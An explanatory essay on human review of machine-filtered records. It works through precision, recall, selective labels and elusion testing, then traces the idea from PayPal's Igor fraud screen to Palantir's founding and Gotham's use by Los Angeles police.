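# Human Review of Machine-Filtered Data: Palantir and Comparable Systems

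## How software reduces a large dataset to a list people can review

When an organisation holds more records than its staff can read, it can use software to score or filter them and pass a short list to analysts, who decide what to do about each item. Banks use this method to look for money laundering, hospitals to spot patients who may have sepsis, and law firms to find the emails their clients must hand over in a lawsuit. Palantir, a US company that sells data software to police forces, armies and immigration authorities, is among the best-known suppliers, though the method is older than the company. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when a person must review or approve the software's output before anything happens.

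Plain search is simpler. A lawyer types in a few keywords and gets back every document that contains them. In a fully automated decision, the software scores the records and nobody looks at the result before it takes effect. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) distinguishes two ways law firms use scoring software. Usually the software picks out the documents that are probably relevant to the case, and people read every one of them. Sometimes people label only a few thousand documents, the software labels the rest, and no one checks its labels one by one. LinkedIn used the second method in an antitrust suit in 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026), a generative AI tool was to make the final decision on whether 204,444 documents were relevant, while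 people checked samples of its answers.

Analysts judge only the records that the software passes to them. The software discards the rest, usually almost the whole dataset, and its decision on those records is final because normally no person sees them.

### From records to action

Filtering starts with collecting records such as payments, emails, arrest reports and network logs. Choices at this stage already remove real cases, and no later stage can recover them. In one lawsuit, LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over its employees' files to cull them before AI review. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the court allowed this because the plaintiffs had objected to such culling in general and never shown that a particular string was too narrow.

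The software then matches records that belong together, a step called entity resolution. For example, one person may appear under a maiden name in one database and with a misspelt address in another.

Then the software scores each record. Under a rule-based system, experts write the conditions themselves, for example that a payment above some amount to a new recipient earns so many points. A trained model works out its own weights from past examples that people have labelled. For documents, Grossman and Cormack describe the process like this: the software breaks each text into features such as words and word fragments, measures how well each feature separates relevant from irrelevant texts among the labelled ones, and combines those measurements into a probability for every new text. (This is logistic regression, a statistical method nearly a century old, and in 2020 they still ranked it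 among the best for the job.)

After software scores the items, somebody has to choose which ones go forward, either every item above a certain score (a threshold) or a fixed number of top-scoring items. Those items form the review queue, which software often sorts so that analysts see the most urgent ones first. Cutting and sorting both use scores, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools for computer-security teams, treats them as separate stages. The distinction matters because sorting cannot recover an item that the filter removed. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026), which presents a system for sorting such a queue, states that the system cannot bring up an attack that earlier software never turned into an incident.

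An analyst then opens an item, looks at the records behind it, and confirms or rejects it. A decision that differs from the software's recommendation is called an override. Confirmation leads to an action, such as freezing an account or opening an investigation. In police work, the item at this stage is only a lead, meaning a person, place or event to investigate, and nothing has been established yet.

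Last, the results become new training examples for the model. In document review this can happen continuously. Grossman and Cormack favour Continuous Active Learning, a procedure whose name they have trademarked. Reviewers label some of the top-scoring documents, the software retrains on those labels and rescores the rest, and the cycle repeats until hardly any of the top-scoring unread documents are relevant.

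### Base rate, precision and recall

Suppose an organisation holds 10 million records and 1,000 of them are real cases of whatever it is looking for. The base rate, the share of all items that are real cases, is then 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Any filter sorts the records into four groups: real cases it flags (true positives, TP), real cases it leaves out (false negatives, FN), other records it flags (false positives, FP) and other records it leaves out (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers test intrusion detectors for industrial plants, sets them out in the standard form:

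- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all the real cases that the filter flags;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of the other records that it flags by mistake;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are real cases.

A loose filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 other records. The resulting queue holds 100,890 items and has a precision of 0.9%, so an analyst opens about 112 items for each real case. At ten minutes an item, one person would need more than nine years to review the queue.

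A strict filter with 50% recall and a 0.005% false-positive rate flags 500 real cases and about 500 false positives. Its precision is therefore about 50%, and one person can review the roughly 1,000 flagged items in about a month.

Many people find the first result hard to believe, since a false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. The reason shows up when precision is written in terms of the base rate:

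precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When real cases are rare, the false-positive rate applies to nearly the whole dataset, while recall applies to only a tiny share of it. If the base rate in the example were 1% instead of 0.01%, the same loose filter would reach a precision of 48%. Precision measured on a test set where real cases are common is therefore a poor guide to the precision of the queue that analysts will get.

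Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. According to Erbacher, the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day never got below one false alarm per thousand harmless events, which in the example would mean 10,000 false alerts against at most 1,000 real ones. Knowing about the fallacy is not much protection. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's built-in commands. The detector produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, and they only later traced the surplus to the base rate.

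Now add a reviewer who confirms 90% of the real cases in the queue and, by mistake, 10% of the false ones.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in the queue | 900 | 500 |
| False alerts in the queue | 99,990 | about 500 |
| Precision of the queue | 0.9% | 50% |
| Right actions after review | 810 | 450 |
| Wrong actions after review | about 10,000 | 50 |
| Real cases missed | 190 | 550 |
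| Missed cases that nobody ever saw | 100 | 500 |

With the strict filter, half the cases in the queue are false, but after review only one action in ten is wrong. The organisation still misses 550 real cases, 500 of which no reviewer saw. Review after a filter can raise precision but can only lower recall, because a reviewer can reject a real case but cannot add one that the filter left out.

The share of real cases that survives every stage is the product of the shares that survive each one. Grossman and Cormack call this end-to-end recall, and here it is 50% × 90% = 45%. In their example, a keyword search, a scoring tool and a human reviewer each find 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, so together they find only 34%. They complain that parties to lawsuits tend to quote one stage's recall as if it were the recall of the whole process.

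A figure of 90% is probably too high for a human reviewer. In two studies of document review that Grossman and Cormack cite, people found on average 59% and 50% of the relevant documents. Carelessness explains some of the misses, and disagreement about what counts as relevant explains others. When two competent teams label the same documents, only about 70% of what one team calls relevant is also relevant to the other. People may find it easier to agree on what counts as fraud or a hacked computer, but wherever the category is fuzzy, "real cases" in these formulas means cases that some chosen judge considers real. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, pushes the 10% figure upwards. A reviewer who approved the whole strict queue would cause 500 wrong actions instead of 50.

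Analysts are also poorly placed to notice low recall, because they can judge precision from the items in their queue but never see the items the software discarded. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the documents from a case about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. According to Grossman and Cormack's account of the study, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but they had found only 20% of all the relevant documents. They were using plain keyword search, but a queue can have high precision and low recall whatever software produced it.

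### Threshold or top k

A threshold passes on every record above a fixed score, so the length of the queue varies. Top-k selection ranks all the records and passes on the first k, whatever their scores. The choice matters mainly when the data change. Suppose the real cases in the example drop from 1,000 to 100. The strict threshold now passes on about 550 records, of which 50 are real cases and 500 are false. A top-1,000 rule adds the next 450 records in the ranking, nearly all of them false. If the real cases instead double to 2,000, the threshold produces a queue of about 1,500, which the staff may not get through. The top-1,000 rule cuts off the surplus, and no one notices that there was more to find.

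Top-k suits organisations whose analysts can review only a fixed number of items in a given time. *DOiT* (2026), a study of how to pick accounts for money-laundering checks, starts comparing selection methods at k = 100 because a bank's case study used a monthly review of 100 alerts as its example. It repeats the comparison for every larger k up to the full pool of candidates, since a method that beats another at 100 items can lose to it at 1,000.

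Systems can also combine a minimum score with a limit on the number of items. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) selected hospital alerts for review by requiring a score of at least 0.15 and then taking no more than the top 20 for each type of clinical action. The researchers did not rely on one threshold for all actions because typical scores differed so much between them that only a few types would have passed. A police force or tax office that applies a single threshold to very different groups of people or offences can expect the same problem.

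*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* favors a loose filter, arguing that it is better for analysts to sift through extra false positives than to miss a real attack. That is sound advice for a team with time to review them. But if a team can examine only 1,000 items and the queue is in no useful order, the loose filter in the example works far worse than the strict one. A random 1,000 of its 100,890 items would contain about nine real cases, compared with 500 from the strict filter.

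Sorting the queue by score may not fully compensate for a poorly chosen threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulated a hospital where software flags patients for possible sepsis and a physician assistant can attend to only some of them. When capacity was low, thresholds based only on the predictions lost up to 50% of the achievable benefit, even when the assistant gave some flagged patients priority. Setting the threshold so that the flags just filled the available capacity worked well when capacity was ample but fell short when it was scarce. The 50% figure comes from simulations of a single setting and may not apply elsewhere. More generally, an organisation cannot choose a good threshold from the model's accuracy alone, and should revisit the threshold immediately if it halves its review staff.

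### Selective labels

In the last stage, results go back into the model, but an organisation learns the truth only about items that someone chose to examine. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and more data does not fix it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a firm sees how a candidate performs only if it hires them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) collects examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing, credit, financial audits, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

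*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the formula Y = Z × Y*, where Y* is the truth about a case (1 if it is real, 0 if not), Z is 1 if someone examined it and 0 if nobody did, and Y is the label in the database. A case that nobody examined gets a Y of 0 whatever the truth is, which is the same entry as for a case that an analyst examined and cleared. A model trained on Y without accounting for Z therefore learns from unexamined cases as if they had all been found innocent.

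Leaving out the unexamined cases is more honest, but it changes what the model estimates. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, people want P(Y=1|X), the probability that a case with features X is real, but the model estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1), the probability that such a case is real given that a human had already decided it was worth examining.

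The worked example shows how its own results can then make a filter look accurate, even if everyone involved is honest and diligent. If 500 of the 1,000 real cases look like past cases and the other 500 look like nothing on file, the strict filter flags the first group and discards the second. The organisation has no way of learning about the real cases that the filter discarded, so when it checks its records a year later, the filter's recall appears to be 100% instead of the true 50%. The new training data contain 450 confirmed cases of the familiar kind and none of the unfamiliar kind, and the retrained model rates the unfamiliar kind no higher than before and may well rate it lower. The 50 false items that the reviewer confirmed also enter the training data as real cases, unless the action that followed exposed the mistake.

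*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers* shows that statistical correction can recover the exact answer if every type of case has some chance of being examined and if, among cases with the same recorded features, the choice to examine is unrelated to the truth. A filter with a hard cutoff violates the first condition because cases below the threshold have no chance of being examined. The second condition fails whenever the people who choose what to examine know something that the data leave out, as a judge does after seeing the defendant in court. In that situation, the paper's results can only narrow down the answer.

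Another approach, proposed in the 2018 paper, relies on expert agreement. When experienced people consistently agree that a type of case is not worth examining, their judgment is used as the missing label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations modeled on a child-abuse hotline, where the outcome becomes known only if a screener takes up the call. The method did best in every simulation except in its known failure mode, when experts are all wrong in the same direction. The model then learns their mistake, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

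### Sampling the discard pile

The direct way to check for real cases the filter missed is to have a person review a random sample of the items it discarded. The share of real cases in the sample estimates the share among all discarded items. Lawyers call this share the elusion rate and the procedure an elusion test. The method has received more practical scrutiny in lawsuits than in any other field, because the opposing side has good reason to doubt the result.

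The test is weak when real cases are rare. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance that a sample of n items contains no real case is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate still consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no real case in the sample. For a sample of 1,000, that is 0.3%. In a discard pile of almost 10 million records, 0.3% is about 30,000 cases, thirty times as many as the example contains. Grossman and Cormack make the same calculation for 1,600 sampled documents and get 0.23%. Their figure is slightly higher than 3/n because the usual calculators allow for error in both directions.

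The strict filter discards 9,999,000 records, of which 500 are real cases, an elusion rate of 0.005%. A random sample of 1,000 discards would contain no real cases about 95% of the time, even though the filter missed half of all real cases. To have a 95% chance of finding even one missed case, staff would need to examine about 60,000 discards, sixty times the number of records in the queue.

Even an exact elusion rate would prove little on its own. Grossman and Cormack imagine a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant and a reviewer who marks every document as irrelevant. The elusion rate is only 1%, but the review has found none of the relevant documents. The number of missed cases therefore has to be compared with the number found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, the size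 that estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a discard pile of 10 million records, two percentage points are 200,000 records. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and pundits of grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples can estimate recall.

A sample of the discards also does not measure the reviewers' own errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on such a sample can make recall look too high. In its worked example, the reviewer confirmed 500 items and a perfect elusion test would find 500 missed cases in the discard pile, which suggests a recall of 50%. But 50 of the confirmed items were false and the reviewer had wrongly rejected another 50 real ones, so recall was 45%. The better design also samples the items the reviewer confirmed and rejected. Grossman and Cormack suggest drawing 400 confirmed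 items, 400 rejected items and 1,600 discards, shuffling them together, and having them labelled by someone who cannot tell which pile each document came from. They insist on this blinding because reviewers' judgments shift when they know the pile or can infer it from the order of the documents.

In July 2023, Favro, the court-appointed special master in the Illinois patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, had to decide whether Deal Genius had searched its emails well enough. For an elusion test, the company had sampled 2,397 documents from its discards and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Applied to all 662,502 discards, that rate implied roughly 530 missed documents, while the company's latest round of searches had produced 54. The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only two hits, and the sample is consistent with anything from about 70 to 2,000 missed documents.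 O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which brought up 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered the company to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible, but the sample was not necessarily faulty, because a random sample of that size from about 600,000 documents will miss all 28 roughly nine times in ten. A targeted search found what Deal Genius's sample had missed. Grossman and Cormack recommend adding such searches, aimed at types of document that the filter might have overlooked, whenever relevant material is rare.

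Whether anyone outside sees the figures depends largely on what the parties agreed beforehand. In *James v. Cerebras*, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the two sides accepted an order in July 2026 that requires a sample of the documents excluded by AI, at 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points, and expects an elusion rate of no more than 3%. For a collection full of relevant documents that may be a real test. Where fewer than 3% of the documents are relevant to begin with, a filter that found nothing at all would pass. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), observe that federal courts have seldom said in general terms what a successful review is, which leaves the parties to write their own standard. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity,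 which makes the tool that LinkedIn used.)

The LinkedIn plaintiffs had no such agreement. They asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. According to Arnold & Porter, she reasoned that LinkedIn had already disclosed its use of such software, as the parties' protocol required, and that courts do not order one side to disclose its search process unless the other identifies a specific deficiency in what it received. The firm thinks this is the right result because it keeps judges from auditing software. But only the party that holds the discarded documents can measure their elusion rate, as ComplexDiscovery points out, so the plaintiffs must show that something is missing before they can see the numbers they need to find out.

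## PayPal's fraud screen and the idea behind Palantir

PayPal, the online payment company, launched its service in October 1999, and by the middle of 2000 thieves were using it to turn stolen card numbers into cash. Roelof Botha, who joined that spring, explains the method in *PayPal*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. A thief entered a stolen card, charged $200 or $300 to it, moved the money through other accounts and withdrew it. A script could repeat this for every card the thief had. When the real cardholder complained, the bank reversed the charge (a chargeback) and PayPal bore the loss.

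Peter Thiel, a co-founder who became chief executive, gives the best-known account of the response in *Zero to One* (2014), a book on startups written with Blake Masters. Staff could not check every payment, so Max Levchin, the co-founder in charge of technology, assembled a team of mathematicians, who studied the fraudulent transfers and wrote software to cancel bogus payments automatically. Within "an hour or two", Thiel writes, the thieves caught on and changed tactics. The same tricks did not fool PayPal's human analysts as easily, so Levchin's engineers rewrote the software to flag the most suspicious transactions for human operators, who made the final judgment. They called the system Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had bragged that PayPal would never stop him.

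PayPal's *System and method for depicting on-line transactions*, a patent by Levchin and a colleague, describes a screen of this kind, though not under the name Igor. The software starts from a payment or account that meets a criterion such as a large amount or unusually frequent activity. It traces the money back to where it entered PayPal and forward to where it left, then draws a network with cards, bank accounts and users as points and payments as lines. Thicker lines show larger sums, and colours show different periods. An analyst can extend a trace, hide details, and compare the network's shape with those of known frauds. A payment that looks harmless on its own may look suspicious once the analyst sees several stolen cards feeding the same account.

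The inventors gave two reasons for keeping a person in the process. Fraud was "amorphous" and required flexibility, and the computers of the day could not compare every group of linked payments with every known pattern when more than 100,000 payments arrived each day. The second reason has weakened as computers have become faster.

### How much Igor achieved

Nearly all the claims for Igor's success come from the founders, and some do not fit PayPal's accounts. Thiel puts the losses in mid-2000 at more than $10 million a month. In Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), a recorded talk by PayPal's founders, the speaker, evidently Levchin, puts them at about $12 million a month in June 2000. But PayPal's *S-1*, a prospectus from June 2002, lists a provision for transaction losses of $11.0 million for all of 2000. PayPal handled about $83 million of payments a month in spring 2000, so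 a $12 million monthly loss would have been about 14% of those payments. The speaker in *Coping with Fraud* puts the peak fraud rate at "well above 1%".

The founders may have been remembering the company's total losses. Excluding goodwill and stock compensation, its operating loss was about $10.8 million a month in that quarter. This is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the speaker's remark that the $12 million came on top of salaries and bonuses.

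The evidence for the fall in the loss rate is stronger. The rate in the table is the provision for losses divided by the value of all payments, both taken from the prospectus. The provision also covers disputes with merchants and unpaid bank transfers.

| Quarter | Payments | Provision for losses | Loss rate | Share of payments funded by card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | $249m | $2.6m | 1.04% | 81% |
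| July–September 2000 | $423m | $5.1m | 1.21% | 74% |
| October–December 2000 | $544m | $3.3m | 0.61% | 57% |
| January–March 2001 | $643m | $3.1m | 0.48% | 49% |
| January–March 2002 | $1,460m | $6.9m | 0.47% | 48% |

The rate halved in the last quarter of 2000 and then levelled off. PayPal attributed the fall to its risk controls, its own technology and customers paying by card less often. If all the losses had come from card payments, the shift away from cards alone would have cut the rate from 1.21% to about 0.93%, which is a little under half of that fall.

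PayPal had other new defences besides Igor, and Sequoia Capital's podcast describes two. One checked that users owned their bank accounts by sending two small deposits and asking for the amounts. The other was an early CAPTCHA, a puzzle in which new users had to read distorted letters. Levchin recalls that it halved the rate of new accounts, and Dave Gausebeck, the engineer who devised it with him, says it instantly stopped the easy automated attacks. Levchin then received an obscene email from the taunting fraudster after whom Igor was named, and took it as proof that the puzzle had worked. The fraudster's first serious defeat therefore seems to have come from an automatic barrier, with no analyst involved.

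Thiel credits the hybrid system with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002, after a loss of $29.3 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Much of that improvement had other causes. Fee income rose from $12.9 million to $48.3 million, and a change in accounting rules removed most of a $16.4 million goodwill charge. The provision for losses rose rather than fell. But at the loss rate of late summer 2000, PayPal would have lost almost $11 million more in that quarter, far more than its $1.2 million profit. Fraud control was therefore necessary for the profit, but nobody has published figures that separate Igor's contribution from the rest, or compared Igor with the best automatic system PayPal could have built.

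### From fraud to terrorism

After selling PayPal to eBay in 2002, Thiel asked what else he could build on the principle that people and computers together could achieve "dramatically better results than either could attain alone". In *Zero to One* he recalls pitching Alex Karp, an old Stanford classmate, and Stephen Cohen, a software engineer, on a company that would apply PayPal's hybrid approach to terrorist networks and financial fraud. They founded Palantir in 2004.

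Cohen (2013) gives a similar account in *The Path to Palantir*, a Stanford talk. He says Thiel proposed to generalise ideas from PayPal's anti-fraud platform and sell the result to the US government for counterterrorism. Cohen and the others had about eight weeks to build a prototype for In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund of the US intelligence agencies, and put most of their effort into what the user would see. The fund's president liked it and told them they had a bright future in video games if counterterrorism did not work out. Lev-Ram (2016) reports in *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data* that In-Q-Tel became the first outside investor, and that until 2010 all of Palantir's customers were in intelligence, law enforcement or defence.

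Thiel thought the CIA relied too much on people and the National Security Agency too much on computers. Palantir's software was to search the data and flag suspicious activity for a trained analyst. Cohen put more weight on the analyst's own reasoning. He argued that computers cannot work out how to frame a problem, and that they find patterns only when someone has already defined the problem tightly. Intelligence data are sparse, and people often sense the connections that matter before they can justify them.

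The idea is much older than either company. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, set it out in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), a paper that Shyam Sankar, a senior Palantir executive, credited in his 2012 TED talk, *The Rise of Human-Computer Cooperation*. Licklider compared the future partnership between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He expected computers to take over that work, while people would set goals, ask the questions and judge the results. People would also handle very improbable situations, which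 were individually rare but together too common to ignore.

Licklider did not count every mixture of people and machines as symbiosis. He excluded systems that had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal", where operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. Thiel's own story of how Igor came about is close to this, which makes Igor an awkward example of symbiosis. An analyst who follows money through the patent's network and decides where to look next is closer to what Licklider had in mind than one who approves or rejects the next item in a queue.

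He also expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the human brain at most tasks eventually, though that might take 10 years or 500. Cohen likewise allowed that some abilities might be uniquely human only "for now". Thiel, by contrast, called people and computers "categorically different" and said worries about replacement could wait until the 22nd century. One of his examples was a supercomputer that had learned in 2012 to recognise cats with 75% accuracy, when a four-year-old could recognise them flawlessly. Ordinary phones now recognise cats well, so that example no longer shows a lasting difference in kind.

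### Why a person might help against an adversary

If a thief learns to evade the software, the analysts who review what it flags never see his transactions. Thiel's account does not explain why adding those analysts would work better than using the software alone.

Human reviewers probably help most by allowing the filter to be looser. Software that cancels payments by itself needs narrow rules, because every false positive blocks an honest customer. A thief can easily probe such rules by sending payments and seeing which go through. If a person checks each alert first, the software can flag much broader signs, such as money from many new accounts converging on one withdrawal. These are harder to avoid because the thief has to get the money out somehow.

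Analysts can also respond to new kinds of fraud sooner than a model that learns from confirmed cases. According to the patent, a chargeback can arrive as late as six months after the payment, so the model has no labels for a new trick when it first appears. An analyst can ask what honest purpose a strange pattern of payments might serve and act the same day. What the analyst notices can then become a new rule. According to *The All Turtles Podcast Episode 46*, a listener's notes on an interview in davidsnotes, Levchin described this division of labour as a loop he had used for 20 years, with computers doing repetitive calculation and people recognising patterns.

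For this to work, people must notice new kinds of cases sooner than software does, and the organisation must have enough review capacity to handle the looser threshold. People don't have to be more accurate than software on familiar cases.

### What research on human judgment found

On familiar cases, people usually do no better than a formula and often do worse. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of experts and statistical rules in predicting outcomes such as success in training, return to crime after parole and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

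William Grove and four colleagues repeated the comparison on a far larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 65. The formulas kept their advantage even against experienced experts, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a tired or impressed expert may not.

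Meehl thought people should sometimes override the formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that the bad exceptions outnumber the good.

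These findings count against letting the analyst make the final decision on every flagged item, which is how Thiel describes Igor. They are weaker evidence against using analysts to find new tricks. Card thieves study the formula in order to defeat it, which patients and students do not usually do. A new method of fraud is a broken-leg case that thieves create on purpose and repeat until it stops working.

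### What experiments with human-AI teams found

Meehl and Grove mostly compared people with formulas, while Palantir's founding claim is about combining the two. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, tested that by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two combined.

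On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But it did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than people or software alone, whichever was better. A vendor can therefore truthfully show that its software improves analysts' work even where the software would do better alone. The average combination did not meet Thiel's harder standard of doing better "than either could attain alone."

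The average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI did better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Tasks that involved choosing between options, as reviewing an alert does, showed losses on average. Results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no clear difference.

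This evidence is discouraging for a review queue, but indirect. In most of the experiments, the person and the AI worked on the same item, and only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance. PayPal's software looked at every payment, which no human team could do. Its analysts also faced opponents who changed their methods, and few laboratory tasks include such opponents.

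*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, reports a later experiment that bears more directly on who should handle which items. People checked factual claims with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and leave the uncertain ones to people. Nearly all the benefit came from that division, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. Applied to Igor, this would mean blocking the most suspicious payments automatically and sending analysts the doubtful ones in the middle, at least for kinds of fraud the software can already detect. This is only one experiment, and again nobody in it was trying to fool the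 AI.

### What makes fraud a favourable case

Card fraud suits this arrangement partly because fraudsters adapt, but also because PayPal found out about the fraud it missed. When it let a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually complained, and the resulting chargeback showed the exact cost. A six-month delay is slow for catching a new trick, but most organisations never learn what their filters wrongly discarded. PayPal could measure roughly how much fraud it had missed and adjust the threshold.

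Fraud was also common enough to make a review queue workable. If the average theft was $250, the losses of spring 2000 amount to roughly one fraudulent payment in 500. At that rate, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 15%. On PayPal's 60,000 payments a day, it would produce about 700 alerts, which would occupy about 15 people full-time at ten minutes per alert.

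Terrorists adapt as well, but they are much rarer. If 1,000 people in a country of 300 million were planning attacks, the same filter would flag about 3 million innocent people along with 900 plotters. Chargebacks reveal fraud that the filter missed, but nothing comparable reveals a missed plotter until there is an attack. Palantir's founders therefore took the hybrid method from fraud detection, where it got constant feedback on its errors, to counterterrorism, where such feedback is rare. Researchers have measured the effect of overrides at child-abuse hotlines, but that setting differs from both, since most of the families are not trying to outwit a score.

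PayPal's mistakes about honest customers were harder to see in its own data because a wrongly blocked payment left no chargeback, so the feedback came from customers. Salon (2001) reported that small traders were trying to organise class actions, and that company representatives admitted errors but defended aggressive methods as necessary. PayPal told investors in its prospectus that it might stop customers withdrawing money when its models flagged their accounts as suspicious, and investigate while the restriction was in place. In those cases the restriction took effect before a person had judged the account. Two proposed class actions in early 2002 accused the company of failing to release legitimate accounts promptly. The plaintiffs could sue because they knew that PayPal had frozen their money, whereas a person whom an intelligence analyst wrongly marks as suspicious may never find out.

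## Palantir Gotham and the Los Angeles police's offender lists

Police forces, armies and intelligence agencies use Palantir's Gotham to search and connect their records. The Los Angeles Police Department began using it in 2011, and its analysts relied on it for Operation LASER, a programme that scored people and gave officers lists of those to watch. The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied both for *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), observing and interviewing 75 people over two and a half years.

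The most detailed public account of Gotham's screens is a guide Palantir wrote for Los Angeles police. Journalists obtained it through a public records request and described it in Vice's *Revealed*. Part of the guide dates from 2016, and the menus have probably changed since then.

### Objects and links

Brayne reports that before Gotham, officers looked up a criminal record in one system, a licence plate in another and traffic tickets in a third. Gotham draws on all these systems and turns their rows into objects. An object can be an entity such as a person or a car, an event such as an arrest, or a document. Each object has properties, such as a date of birth, and links to other objects, such as the car a person owns.

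Palantir calls this model of people, places, events and links an ontology. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, written for Gotham's sister product, lists types of object, link and action (the changes that users may make). Customers define the types themselves, and their choices can affect who appears in police files. An officer gave Brayne a network diagram centred on a man with a high LASER score. In the anonymised version she published, lines connect him to people, cars, addresses and phone numbers, and a line can stand for a sibling, a lover, a co-worker or someone arrested alongside him. People can enter police files through such links without ever having dealt with the police. Brayne calls them the "secondary surveillance network".

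Customers can also design a summary page for each type of object. Ryan Beiermeister, then Gotham's product manager, told the technology writer Gourley around 2019 that an analyst can use such a page to answer their first ten questions within seconds, such as whether a person has travelled anywhere suspicious. But whoever designs the page decides what every analyst sees first.

### From a query to a short list

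An investigator with three shop robberies to solve might have a witness who remembers a silver car whose plate began with 7AB. She opens the Graph, a canvas where Gotham draws objects as points and links as lines, and a search form beside it. The form requires a purpose, which can be just a case number or a suspect's name. She enters the case number, types 7AB* (the asterisk stands for any characters) and chooses which databases to search.

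Suppose she gets back 60 vehicle records from the city police and the county sheriff. She reads them and keeps the 14 that describe a silver car. Several are records of the same car, because an arrest report, a parking ticket and a stop each produced one. She selects the matching records and clicks "Resolve", and Gotham combines them, leaving five cars.

Next she right-clicks the cars and chooses SearchAround, which brings up every object linked to them and adds 16 person records. To see which records belong together, she opens the Histogram, a bar chart of how many records share each name, birth date or licence number. (Vice describes the Histogram as a web of connections, which better fits the Graph.) Palantir advises starting with unique identifiers such as driving licence numbers, and tells officers that records with the same name, birth date and licence number are "probably for the same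 person". She merges the matching records, which leaves nine people. In this guide, entity resolution is a human judgment made with the software's help.

She moves the objects to the Map, draws a circle around each shop, and searches for the five plates in photographs from automatic licence plate readers, which are cameras on police cars and at junctions that record every passing vehicle. She then uses a timeline to discard everything outside the hours of the robberies. Two of the cars passed near two of the shops during those hours. Three of the nine people have links to those cars, and they make up her short list.

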